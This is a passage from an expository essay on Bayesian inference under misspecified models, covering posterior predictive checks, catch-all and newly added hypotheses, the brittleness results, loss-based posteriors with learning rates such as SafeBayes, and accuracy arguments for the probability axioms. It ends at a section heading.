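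Nalborczyk therefore counted how often the record switched between presence and absence. The real record had 28 switches. Ten thousand simulated records had 42 on average, and only 71 had 28 or fewer, giving a p-value of 0.007. Attendance came in runs, apparently because it varied with the time of day. If Nalborczyk had used total attendance as the statistic, the model would have passed easily, because the simulated totals are centred close to 55 by construction.

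The builder could discover her mistake in the same way. After a hundred storms she will probably have settled on lines close to x − 1/6. Suppose she checks the average wind speed in the ten fiercest storms. In data simulated from her fitted lines, this average is about 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.04. In the real data it will be about 0.90, which fewer than one simulation in a thousand would typically reach. She would not discover the mistake by checking the average over all hundred storms. Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing statistics that are sensitive to the errors that would spoil the inference one cares about, so the builder's aim can influence which statistic she checks even though it is not part of the likelihood.

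### Falsification without belief

Gelman and Shalizi build a philosophy of science on this practice. They treat Bayesian inference as a way to deduce what follows from a set of assumptions and some data, and they think scientists learn most when those consequences clash with what they observe. They reject the view that science proceeds by raising and lowering the posterior probabilities of rival theories.

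This is close to Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories, except that a very low p-value is evidence against a model but doesn't refute it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no series of tosses is strictly incompatible with a fair coin. A high p-value supports the model only if the check would probably have given a low one had the model been wrong in the relevant way. Mayo calls such a test severe.

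On this view the prior isn't a degree of belief either, so the interpretive problem does not arise. Gelman and Shalizi compare the prior to the penalties that non-Bayesian statisticians use to keep a model from fitting noise in the data. The prior is one of the model's assumptions, and a check can discredit it along with the others.

Gelman and Shalizi argue that people can still rely on a false model's results if the model resembles the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter. Passing severe checks is evidence that it does.

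Their best example comes from Gelman's work with the political scientist Gary King on the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. They began with a standard model in which redistricting shifts a state's partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model did not fit, because bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much more strongly in states that had kept their districts than in states that had redrawn them. When Gelman and King let the strength of this relationship vary, the conclusion changed completely. The main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party had benefited from it, rather than to help one party.

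This test used no rival model, which is an advantage over comparing posteriors. Around 1900, for example, physicists could see that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although they had nothing to replace it with. Gelman and Shalizi are reluctant to choose between rival models even when they have them. Political scientists have debated whether voters prefer the party closest to their own position or a more extreme party on their own side. Gelman would fit a larger model in which voters' choices reflect both preferences.

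### Objections to checking

The most basic objection is that Bayes' rule doesn't justify the check. The statistician Mark Schervish argued that if the hypothesis set contains every distribution an inquirer is willing to consider, she can't reject it without giving up on probability models altogether, and if it doesn't, she should add the missing ones and update. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can follow this advice, because nobody can list all the distributions that might be correct. They seem right, but their reply implies that an inquirer needs something other than Bayes' rule to decide when to abandon a model.

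In the comments on *G.A. Barnard*, a post on her blog, Mayo asks self-described falsificationist Bayesians to state the rule by which they declare a model falsified. A fixed p-value threshold would be a poor rule, because with enough data even a trivial error in the model will lead to rejection. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, ten million tosses will almost certainly show that it isn't fair, though few people would care. Gelman and Shalizi assume from the start that the model is false and check it to learn where it fails and how badly, so the decision to replace it is a matter of judgment.

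Another objection is that the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. Suppose an inquirer estimates the mean of some measurements with a flat prior, then uses the sample average as the statistic for checking the model. The simulated averages will be centred on the observed one, so the p-value will be 0.5 whatever the data are.

Usually the problem is milder. Suppose the inquirer has two measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 and checks whether the first is surprisingly high. If the model is true, an ordinary test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The posterior predictive check does so only about 0.2% of the time, because a high first measurement also raises the estimated mean. With ten measurements, the rate is 3.4%. The check is therefore too lenient, especially when there are few data for each parameter. She can avoid this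 by fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest, but then she has less data for each task.

A failed check also doesn't show what to believe instead. Too few switches in the attendance record might mean that attendance depends on the time of day, that friends signed up together, or that it rained on two of the days. Mayo notes in her comment that many different models could pass the test that the old one failed. The psychologist can add all three explanations to her hypotheses and compare them by Bayes' rule, but she will have come up with them, and their priors, after seeing the data.

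### "Something else"

A Bayesian can include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is true", from the beginning, but Bayes' rule then requires the probability of the data given that hypothesis, which nobody knows. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage debated this in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* reprints. Barnard said that probabilities can add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that scientists can never list everything that might explain their data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list with "something else", which is usually very improbable. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else".

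The missing number can matter even if the catch-all has a low prior. In a story from *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one. If she began with even odds, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

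Suppose she had set aside a prior probability of 1% for "something else". If five positive tests are impossible under that hypothesis, the probability of a careless kitchen is still nearly 1. If they are certain under it, the probability of a careless kitchen is 1.6%. She has no idea where the likelihood lies between these extremes, so she has no definite posterior for either kind of kitchen. She can still say that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one.

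In the same discussion the statistician Dennis Lindley was content with such comparisons. He took a posterior to be conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and said that if someone thinks of a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Barnard objected that likelihood ratios already give these comparisons without any catch-all, whereas probability was supposed to measure how a hypothesis fares against all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of. He added that a probability of one third from one experiment need not mean the same as one third from another if the experimenters considered different alternatives. Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians know at the start that their answers are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

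### Adding hypotheses later

The inspector now suspects that her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. Standard Bayesian inference can't take this possibility into account, because it assigns probability 0 to any hypothesis outside the set.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that adds a second rule for such occasions. They draw on Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have a positive probability but no numerical value, and John Earman, who later described new theories as "shaved off" from it. In the version that Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend, the inspector normally ignores the catch-all and updates by Bayes' rule within her current set. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it a prior as if she had considered it from the start, and scales down the older priors so that their ratios stay the same.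 Then she applies Bayes' rule to the old data again.

If all three hypotheses get equal priors, the same five tests that seemed to show the kitchen was careless now make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if contaminated strips get a prior of only 1%, they end up 63 times as probable.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that on their account every probability is conditional on the current hypothesis set, much as Sprenger holds. They also give no criterion for when to look for new hypotheses. A predictive check could help. Even if the kitchen is careless, only about three in 10,000 sets of five dishes would be entirely infected, so finding five infected dishes out of five is a good reason to suspect that the hypothesis set is missing something.

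Earman worried that under such schemes, later theories would have to share an ever smaller remainder of prior probability. He also worried about double counting. The inspector, for example, comes up with the hypothesis of contaminated strips to explain the five positive tests, and then counts those tests as evidence for it.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that the greater danger is that new hypotheses may end up too probable. Suppose a coin is fair, and an inquirer gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.5. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did, and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The inquirer gives this new hypothesis a prior of only 0.001. But its likelihood is 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis has a likelihood of about one in a million, so the new hypothesis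 ends up about 2,000 times as probable as the true one.

Further tosses will discredit the new hypothesis, but by then someone may have proposed another. Even if each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, a somewhat longer run of tosses more than makes up for the smaller prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an open-minded Bayesian can be misled in this way forever, even though the true hypothesis is in her set. This cannot happen if people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses.

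Their remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. They set a new hypothesis's likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the inquirer gave those observations, so its posterior starts out equal to its prior. If the total prior for new hypotheses is limited and someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, the inquirer's forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities.

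A serious drawback is that earlier evidence doesn't count toward a new hypothesis. If the inspector assigns a prior of 1% to the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, its probability stays at 1% despite the five positive tests, and she needs three more positive results before it becomes the most probable explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their account specifically so that old evidence could support a new theory. The guarantee also doesn't help the linguist, because nobody will ever propose the full, true history of a language family.

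### Very large hypothesis sets

An inquirer can start with an enormous set of hypotheses instead of enlarging a small one step by step. Statisticians call a set nonparametric if no fixed, finite list of numbers can index its members. The builder could use a Gaussian process, a prior over curves under which wind speeds at similar pressures are likely to be similar. It can approximate any continuous curve, so she needn't choose between lines, parabolas and cubics. Under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates near the true curve, and she can then choose her line as she did with the parabolas.

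Gelman and Shalizi welcome nonparametric methods but doubt that they make checking unnecessary. A nonparametric model still requires assumptions, for instance that errors in different storms are independent. Statisticians choose the prior because they can compute with it, and hardly anyone could claim that it describes their beliefs about curves. If a well-behaved model with a fixed number of parameters is true, its 95% posterior intervals contain the true value in about 95% of large samples. This guarantee can fail in nonparametric models, which are infinite-dimensional.

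A more radical worry is that nobody could specify such a prior completely. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, ask how much the unspecified part matters. Suppose an inquirer wants to estimate the mean of a quantity X that lies between 0 and 1, and allows every distribution on that range. She states her prior probabilities for the averages of X, X², X³ up to some power k, then considers every prior that agrees with them. They prove that, however large k is and however much data she has, the posterior estimates of the mean under these priors range all the way from 0 to 1 if she records the data finely enough. The theorem requires only that her stated probabilities have a density.

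A simpler case shows how this can happen. The inquirer makes a single measurement, 0.5, and considers a family of distributions whose means run from near 0 to near 1. With a flat prior, her estimate of the mean is 0.5. Now suppose that the probability of a tiny interval around 0.5 is divided by a billion in every distribution except those with means very close to 1. The interval can be so narrow that no realistic amount of other data would distinguish the altered family from the original. But the measurement fell inside it, so the posterior moves almost entirely to the unaltered distributions, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

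Brittleness arises when outcomes are continuous, or nearly so, and the inquirer allows all the priors that fit a finite description. Problems with a few discrete outcomes are not brittle in this way. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads on all ten tosses, the probability that it is the odd one is 0.91. Miscounting the coins by two barely changes that probability.

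An obvious objection is that these priors are contrived, since the gap must sit exactly where the measurement will fall, and nobody would choose such a prior before seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would discredit all testing of conclusions against a range of priors. They also deny that one can simply exclude priors that make the data very improbable.

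Owhadi and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn from data conflicts with robustness. They require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. In their example, the inquirer wants the probability that X is at least 0.75, and has stated only that she expects its mean to be 0.375. Before she sees the data, the permitted priors give estimates of at most 0.5. If α is 1, all the distributions make the data equally probable, so she learns nothing and the upper limit stays at 0.5. The limit rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to 0.99 if α is 10, however much data she has.

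However, these are worst cases over a huge class of priors, so they don't show that a prior chosen in advance for ordinary reasons is likely to give an extreme answer. They do show that a finite description of a prior can't certify a conclusion, which matters to an engineer who must guarantee that a structure is safe. A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), adds that the brittleness holds more generally and does not seem to be primarily due to the Bayesian method.

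Owhadi and colleagues also observe that successful applications of Bayesian inference often include a non-Bayesian test of how well it performs. A predictive check would expose the altered family above. The fitted model predicts measurements very close to 1, and only about one simulated measurement in a thousand would be as low as 0.5. But a check may not catch every such prior, particularly when the inquirer cares about events too rare to appear in her data.

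### Small worlds

Savage did not expect anyone to apply the theory to everything at once. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first literally would mean foreseeing every possible development in one's life and planning a response to each. Savage thought this absurd, and held that people instead isolate a "small world" that leaves out most of the distinctions in the full "grand world". Within a small world, an inquirer can list the possibilities, give them probabilities and update by Bayes' rule. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that Savage and the other founders of Bayesian decision theory meant the rule to apply outside small worlds, but add that scientists care about the grand world.

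Someone still has to judge whether a particular small world is good enough, and Savage admitted he had no usable criterion. In the discussion with Barnard, he used the example of the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A chemist can spread probability over all possible temperatures and update on her thermometer readings. But this assumes that californium melts, and it might instead turn directly into vapour or soften gradually like glass. Savage answered that Bayes' rule gives the probability of each melting point, given that there is one. If the chemist heats her sample and sees vapour but no liquid, she has to change the question before she can use the rule any further.

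## How can beliefs be updated by losses instead of likelihoods?

An inquirer who checks her hypotheses and replaces the bad ones still uses the likelihood to compare those she keeps. Some statisticians replace the likelihood with a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis did on the data. They then move probability towards hypotheses with small losses. The inquirer chooses the loss to suit her purpose.

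This departs less from Bayes' rule than it seems to, because Bayes' rule already balances a loss against the prior. Suppose an inquirer may choose any distribution q over her hypotheses as her new beliefs. She wants q to favour hypotheses that fit the data, but she also wants it to stay near her prior. So she minimises

(average of −log P(E | H) under q) + KL(q, prior)

Both terms are averages under q, so she can combine them into the average of log [q(H) / (P(E | H) × P(H))]. By Bayes' rule, P(E | H) × P(H) equals P(H | E) × P(E). The sum is therefore

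KL(q, posterior) − log P(E)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q is the posterior. Bayes' rule solves the problem exactly.

Take the bent coin again, with even odds on the 1% and 25% hypotheses, and suppose it lands heads once:

| New beliefs | Average log loss | Divergence from prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on each (no change) | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 100% on "25%" | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
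| 96% on "25%" (Bayes' rule) | 1.51 | 0.53 | 2.04 |

This calculation does not require either hypothesis to be true. Jewson concludes that the posterior stays valid under misspecification for anyone who accepts these two terms as the right way to grade beliefs. But someone who doubts that the log loss suits her purpose can change that term and keep the rest.

### Replacing the log loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, do exactly this. With any other loss in the first term, the same algebra gives

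new probability of H ∝ prior probability of H × exp(−loss of H on the data)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the loss-based posterior, which many statisticians call a Gibbs posterior. If the loss is minus the log likelihood, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

The probabilities are now about which hypothesis has the smallest average loss over the population the data come from. With squared loss, for example, that hypothesis is the population mean, and with absolute loss it is the median. The inquirer doesn't have to specify how the data are distributed around the mean or median.

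Suppose five measured lengths, in centimetres, are 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 50. Their mean, 18.02, minimises the total squared loss, and their median, 10.1, minimises the total absolute loss. Updating a flat prior with half the squared error as the loss gives a 95% interval from 17.1 to 18.9, which contains none of the measurements. Using absolute loss instead gives an interval from 9.5 to 11.1. Changing the last length to 500 would move the first interval up by 90 cm but would not noticeably move the second.

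The loss she should use depends on what the lengths represent. If she measured one rod five times and misread the tape once, she wants an estimate close to 10.1. If she measured five different rods and pays for them by the centimetre, she needs the mean, because the long rod costs more than the other four combined.

An orthodox Bayesian could obtain both answers from likelihoods. Apart from a constant, half the squared error is the log loss of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the absolute error is the log loss of a distribution with a sharp peak and fatter tails. But the Bayesian would have to assume that the measurements follow one of these distributions. Some useful losses match no distribution. For example, the loss that the statistician John Tukey recommended for regression levels off for large errors, so the exponential of minus the loss stays above a positive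 value and has an infinite total.

### The coherence argument

The formula's use of an exponential needs explaining. With some other formulas, an inquirer's beliefs would depend on whether she updated after each observation or once on the total losses. Suppose she divides each hypothesis's probability by 1 plus its loss and then rescales. On each of two observations, hypothesis A has a loss of 1 and hypothesis B has a loss of 0. If she updates after each observation, the odds on A against B fall to a half of their original value and then to a quarter. If she updates once on the total losses, 2 and 0, they fall only to a third.

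Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on two data sets in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. They call this coherence, and they add four assumptions:

- It makes no difference whether the inquirer drops some of the hypotheses before she updates or afterwards.
- If the losses of some hypotheses go up and the others stay the same, the first group's probability goes down.
- If every hypothesis has the same loss, no probability changes.
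- Adding the same number to every loss has no effect.

With three or more hypotheses, these assumptions force the exponential form. The proof is easiest to follow in odds, which *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* uses for a closely related theorem. By the first and last assumptions, the new odds between two hypotheses, f(d, t), depend only on the difference between their losses, d, and their old odds, t. Equal losses leave the odds unchanged, so f(0, t) = t.

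Now take hypotheses A, B and C. The odds of A to C are always the odds of A to B times the odds of B to C, so

f(d + e, t × s) = f(d, t) × f(e, s)

If B and C have equal losses, then e is 0 and the last factor is just s. So f(d, t × s) = f(d, t) × s, which means that the new odds are proportional to the old ones. They must have the form t × g(d), for some function g of the difference in losses. Coherence then requires g(d + e) = g(d) × g(e). Since larger losses must lower the odds, only an exponential will do:

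g(d) = exp(−w × d)

for some positive number w. The argument leaves w open.

Bissiri and colleagues also derive the formula from the optimisation. They prove that, within a broad class of measures of distance from the prior, only the KL divergence makes the resulting updates coherent.

### Vassend's objections

In *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, Vassend calls the argument interesting but finds several faults in it. The most serious fault concerns what the probabilities mean. If every hypothesis is false, a hypothesis's probability can't be the probability that it is true, and Vassend doubts that the decision theory behind the argument makes sense under any other interpretation.

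Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argue in the preprint of their paper that the inquirer has to think only about which parameter value is best for her decision, not about a true value that doesn't exist. For example, a population has a median whether or not anyone can describe its distribution, so it makes sense to ask how probable it is that the median lies between 10 and 11 cm.

This gives the prior a clear meaning, but the update is harder to defend, as it was on Vassend's verisimilitude reading. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 5% or 20%, with equal probability, and the inquirer's only hypotheses are 1% and 25%. The 1% hypothesis has the lower expected log loss in the first case, and the 25% hypothesis does in the second. After one head, the probability that 25% is better should be 0.8, but the formula again gives 0.96 because it ignores how probable heads is in each case. Bissiri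 and colleagues assume that the new beliefs depend only on the losses and the prior. Critics have more reason to reject this assumption than to reject coherence.

Vassend also objects that the class of distance measures excludes every member of another well-known family, the Bregman divergences, except the KL divergence. One of the excluded measures is the sum of squared differences between probabilities. An inquirer who used it would subtract losses from her probabilities, as in one of Vassend's own updating rules, instead of multiplying them by an exponential. The version of the argument with three hypotheses doesn't involve distances, but it assumes that an inquirer who drops some hypotheses should rescale the rest by multiplication. Vassend thinks this assumption also needs a defence.

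Finally, the argument covers only losses that add up over observations, and the builder's loss, the largest error, does not. Suppose line A has a largest error of 3 knots in each of two years, while line B has a largest error of 4 knots in the first year and 1 knot in the second. If the builder updates once a year and adds the losses, B has the lower total, 5 against A's 6. But over both years, A's largest error is 3 knots and B's is 4, so A is the line she wants. Vassend notes that even the log likelihood adds up this way only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis.

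She could repair this by counting only how much each year's data increase a line's largest error. A's losses would then be 3 and 0, and B's would be 4 and 0. With a loss that adds up, the gap between a good and a bad hypothesis grows with the data, and so does the inquirer's confidence. But the gap between A and B may stay at 1 knot however many storms the builder records. Because measurements contain noise, the largest error in a long record will also usually depend more on one unlucky measurement than on the line.

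### Losses that resist outliers

Much of the work on loss-based posteriors since 2016 has been about bad data. The log loss has no upper limit, so one reading from a jammed gauge could reverse a comparison between two hypotheses about wind speeds. The usual Bayesian remedy is a distribution with fatter tails, but Jewson cites work on regression in which outliers still influenced the results under Student's t distribution, a popular fat-tailed choice.

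One alternative comes from the beta divergence. For a hypothesis p and an observation x, the loss is

−p(x)^β / β + (sum of p(y)^(1+β) over all outcomes y) / (1 + β)

where β is a positive number that the inquirer chooses, and an integral replaces the sum for continuous quantities. An observation with a probability near 0 makes the first term nearly 0, which is the worst it can be, so no single reading can do unlimited damage. As β approaches 0, the comparisons between hypotheses become those of the log loss.

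For the five lengths, with β = 0.5 and normal hypotheses that all have a standard deviation of 1, the best mean is 10.03, almost exactly the average of the four short lengths. With the same β, the gauge's jammed reading counts against the correct wind-speed hypothesis less than one ordinary reading counts for it on average. With the log loss, the jammed reading outweighed fifty ordinary readings.

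If the hypothesis set contains the truth, changing β does not change which hypothesis the posterior eventually concentrates on, because the beta divergence, like the KL divergence, is zero only at the true distribution. The inquirer needs somewhat more data to find it. If the set doesn't contain the truth, the closest hypothesis depends on β. With β = 1, the loss is the quadratic score of the first section, halved and with its sign reversed. For the coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the 1% hypothesis did better on that score, whereas the 25% hypothesis did better on the log score. The closest hypothesis switches from 25% to 1% as β rises past about 0.32.

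The maximum mean discrepancy does not use the probabilities p(x) at all. It compares data simulated from a hypothesis with the real data by averaging each function in a large class of smooth functions over both datasets and taking the largest difference between the two averages. One extreme reading among a hundred can shift such an average only slightly. The method also works for hypotheses that a computer can simulate but whose likelihood nobody can calculate. Again, the hypothesis with the smallest discrepancy is generally not the one with the smallest KL divergence, unless one of the hypotheses is true.

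Calling a loss "robust" can be misleading praise, because a robust loss gives little weight to observations that fit badly with most of the data. This is sensible when those observations come from a jammed gauge, but if an insurer's worst year comes from one freak storm, that storm may be the observation that matters to the insurer.

### How much should a loss count?

The coherence argument does not determine w, the number that multiplies every loss, which statisticians call the learning rate. If w is 0, the inquirer ignores her data, and if it is very large, she puts nearly all her probability on the hypothesis with the smallest loss.

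The log loss has a natural value of w, which is 1, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so have a fixed scale. Other losses have no such scale. Suppose the inquirer records her five lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres, which makes her absolute losses ten times as large. With the same w, the best value is still 10.1 cm, but her 95% interval shrinks from 9.5–11.1 cm to 9.96–10.24 cm, even though she has learned nothing new about the rods.

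Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, argue that no axiom will determine the rate. They work with possibility functions, which grade hypotheses from 0 to 1 and give the best a grade of exactly 1, without requiring the grades to sum to 1. They derive the same exponential formula in two ways, and neither fixes the rate. They also write that "one cannot learn how well one knows something", because an inquirer who picks the rate that makes the data most plausible will always pick the smallest rate she allows.

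With ordinary probabilities, an analyst can at least require her intervals to contain the true value as often as their stated level. If the hypotheses assume a standard deviation of 1 and the real one is 3, her 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. A learning rate of w widens the interval by a factor of 1/√w, so w = 1/9 makes it three times as wide, and it then contains the true mean 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives the general rule for this example, which is to set w to the assumed variance divided by the real variance.

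The learning rate changes the width of the interval, but with a flat prior it doesn't move the centre. No learning rate will move the squared-loss estimate to 10.1, or make the likelihood favour the builder's line. A single rate also can't correct several intervals at once. If a second quantity had a real standard deviation of 0.5, its interval would need a rate of 4. Jewson therefore also discusses methods that reshape the loss itself to give the posterior the right spread for every parameter.

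### SafeBayes

The regression with half its points at zero showed that a rate below 1 can sometimes improve the predictions as well. There the prior was not flat, and it favoured simple models. Grünwald and van Ommen use an algorithm called SafeBayes to choose the rate from the data:

1. Pick a rate between 0 and 1.
2. Go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the posterior from the earlier observations, using that rate.
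3. Record the log loss of each hypothesis on the new observation, and average these losses with the posterior probabilities as weights.
4. Add up the averages over all the observations.
5. Repeat for other rates, and keep the rate with the smallest total.

The third step scores each hypothesis's forecast separately and then averages the losses, whereas the usual practice is to average the forecasts and score the result. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 and equal weights, the average of the two separate losses is 0.714, while the averaged forecast is 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.693. In the regression, ordinary Bayes scored well on the loss of the averaged forecast by mixing many bad curves. SafeBayes uses the average of the separate losses, so mixing does not improve the score.

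There is a neat reason why a small enough rate should help. Let q be the true distribution and p* the closest hypothesis to it. Replace each hypothesis p by

q × (p / p*)^w

In this new set, the closest hypothesis becomes q itself, so the set contains the truth. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the new set gives the same posterior as updating on the old set with learning rate w, because q and p* are the same for every hypothesis and cancel. The only requirement is that none of the new functions total more than 1, since those that do aren't probability distributions. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, this holds exactly when w is 1/9 or less.

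Nobody can carry out this construction, because it uses the unknown q, and it doesn't always work. For the fair coin, no positive rate passes the test, because the odds between 0.4 and 0.6 still become extreme at any fixed rate, though more slowly at lower rates.

In one run of the polynomial regression, with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and performed very well where ordinary Bayes had overfitted. Across their experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes predicted much better than ordinary Bayes when the hypothesis set was wrong, and hardly worse when it was right. They also tried treating the rate as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule, but this didn't lower the rate nearly enough.

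### Other ways to set the rate

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes, which is designed to predict well, with three methods that have other goals. They used simulated data and mainly measured how often each method's 95% intervals contained the right value.

Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker choose the rate so that the inquirer expects to learn as much from the real data as she would by applying ordinary Bayes to data that fitted her hypotheses. In the normal example, their formula gives a rate of at least 1/3, so the interval contains the true mean at most 74% of the time. Simon Lyddon and colleagues randomly reweight the observations many times and find the best hypothesis each time. They then choose the rate that makes the posterior's spread match the spread of those best hypotheses. In the normal example, this gives a rate of 1/9 when there is plenty of data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin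 (a co-author of the comparison) choose the rate by checking coverage directly. They draw new samples from the recorded data, compute an interval from each, and adjust the rate until 95% of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data.

All four methods did well when the hypotheses were only slightly wrong. In the normal example, the intervals from SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's method became unreliable as the error in the standard deviation grew. In a regression where the noise varied strongly with one predictor, only Syring and Martin's method kept the coverage of its intervals near 95%. It takes more computing than most, and Wu and Martin admit that nobody has proved it works in general.

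Wu and Martin's last experiment is the best argument for choosing the right loss before setting the rate. Doctors sometimes want to know how far a measurement such as blood pressure must improve before patients report feeling better. Wu and Martin first estimated this threshold through logistic regression, a standard likelihood for yes-or-no answers. When the regression was badly wrong, no method of setting the rate corrected the intervals. Then they used a loss that counts the patients a threshold misclassifies. With this loss, Syring and Martin's method reached 95% coverage at every sample size. SafeBayes chose rates that were too high, and its intervals sometimes had coverage far below 95%.

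Bissiri and colleagues offer a choice of methods for setting the weight on the loss. For squared loss, one method gives a weight of 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data. If the standard deviation is 3, the weight is 1/18, which is equivalent to a rate of 1/9 on the log loss. Another method is to imagine a data set, decide what odds it would justify between two hypotheses, and calculate the rate that would produce those odds.

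That advice can allow a wide range of rates. Their preprint groups sixteen southern American states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. Two reasonable ways of setting the rate gave 0.0036 and 0.0012, which they describe as quite stable. But tripling the rate cubes the odds that come from the data, so a grouping that the data favoured by 10 to 1 at the lower rate would be favoured by 1,000 to 1 at the higher.

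Jewson's review describes a young, fast-moving field in which most calibration methods aim for coverage in repeated samples. Bayesians have often regarded this as a frequentist standard.

### Evidence or aim?

A loss-based posterior reflects more than what the inquirer wants, even though she chose the loss. Her aim determines which question she asks, such as whether she wants the mean length or the median, but the data determine which answers have small losses. The rate of 1/9 also depends on how widely the measurements vary, not on her wishes. With one unknown quantity and plenty of data, a calibrated posterior gives an interval for a real feature of the world, and such intervals contain the true value about as often as their stated probability.

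The individual probabilities are less clearly trustworthy. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that someone who uses a loss-based posterior must be prepared to offer bets at its odds, like any other Bayesian. In the example of the coin whose chance of heads is 5% or 20%, the rate that gives the right odds is 0.43 after a head and 0.62 after a tail. No single rate works for both, so someone who knew the two possible chances could profit from an inquirer who bet at a fixed rate.

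Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, use the loss only after updating on the data. They begin with beliefs about the entire distribution of the data and update these by ordinary Bayesian inference. Then they draw possible distributions from the posterior, find the value with the smallest expected loss under each, and report how often each value comes up. The builder similarly learned a parabola first and then looked for the best line. Luo and colleagues also use the spread of these results to set the learning rate of a loss-based posterior.

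This approach requires a prior over entire distributions, with the difficulties that such priors bring. The simplest version, the Bayesian bootstrap, assumes that only values already in the data can occur, and puts random weights on them. For five different rods with the lengths above, it gives a probability of about 6% that the median of all the rods is 50 cm. This is plausible, because if half of all rods were that long, a sample of five would contain at most one of them about 19% of the time. The loss-based posterior with absolute loss and a rate of 1 gives a median of 50 cm a probability of practically zero, so someone who trusted it would bet almost any sum against that median after measuring only five rods.

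## What justifies an updating rule when truth is not the aim?

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's argument for the loss-based posterior covers only losses that add up over observations. In *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, Vassend looks for an argument that would work with any evidential measure. Such an argument has to show why judgments about which hypothesis is best should obey the probability axioms, and then how evidence should change those judgments.

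### From the true hypothesis to the best one

To justify the axioms, Vassend adapts an argument about accuracy. Ideally, an inquirer would give probability 1 to the true hypothesis and 0 to every other, so we can measure the inaccuracy of her numbers by their distance from that ideal. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and she gives each of them 0.6. Whichever is true, the sum of the squared differences from the ideal is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. If she gave each 0.5, the sum would be 0.50 in either case. She can therefore tell, without knowing which hypothesis is true, that her numbers are less accurate than they could be.

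Joel Predd and colleagues proved the general result for distances that are Bregman divergences, such as the squared distance. For any numbers that violate the probability axioms, some set of probabilities is closer to the ideal in every case. If the numbers are already probabilities, no alternative is closer in every case.

Vassend points out that the proof does not rely on the concept of truth. If the ideal is instead to assign 1 to the best hypothesis and 0 to the rest, the same theorem shows that the numbers assigned to claims of the form "H is best" should also obey the probability axioms.

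This requires that exactly one hypothesis be best. If two hypotheses tie and the ideal gives each of them 1, an inquirer who gives both 0.6 is at a distance of 0.32 from the ideal, while one who gives both 0.5 is farther away, at 0.50. An infinite set of hypotheses may also have no best member, because for every hypothesis there is a better one. Vassend assumes that neither case occurs, and considers exact ties unlikely in practice.

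This kind of distance may not suit someone who wants a good hypothesis rather than a true one. Vassend says only that the conditions on the distance seem no less plausible for "best" than for "true". But suppose the hypotheses about a coin's chance of heads are 24%, 25% and 80%, and 25% is best. An inquirer who gives probability 0.6 to 25% and 0.4 to 24% has the same squared distance from the ideal as one who gives the 0.4 to 80%. If only truth matters, the two errors are equally bad, but someone who cares about closeness will think the second inquirer did much worse. The philosopher Graham Oddie has argued that theories of verisimilitude conflict with the accuracy approach.

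### Why the standard arguments for Bayes' rule do not carry over

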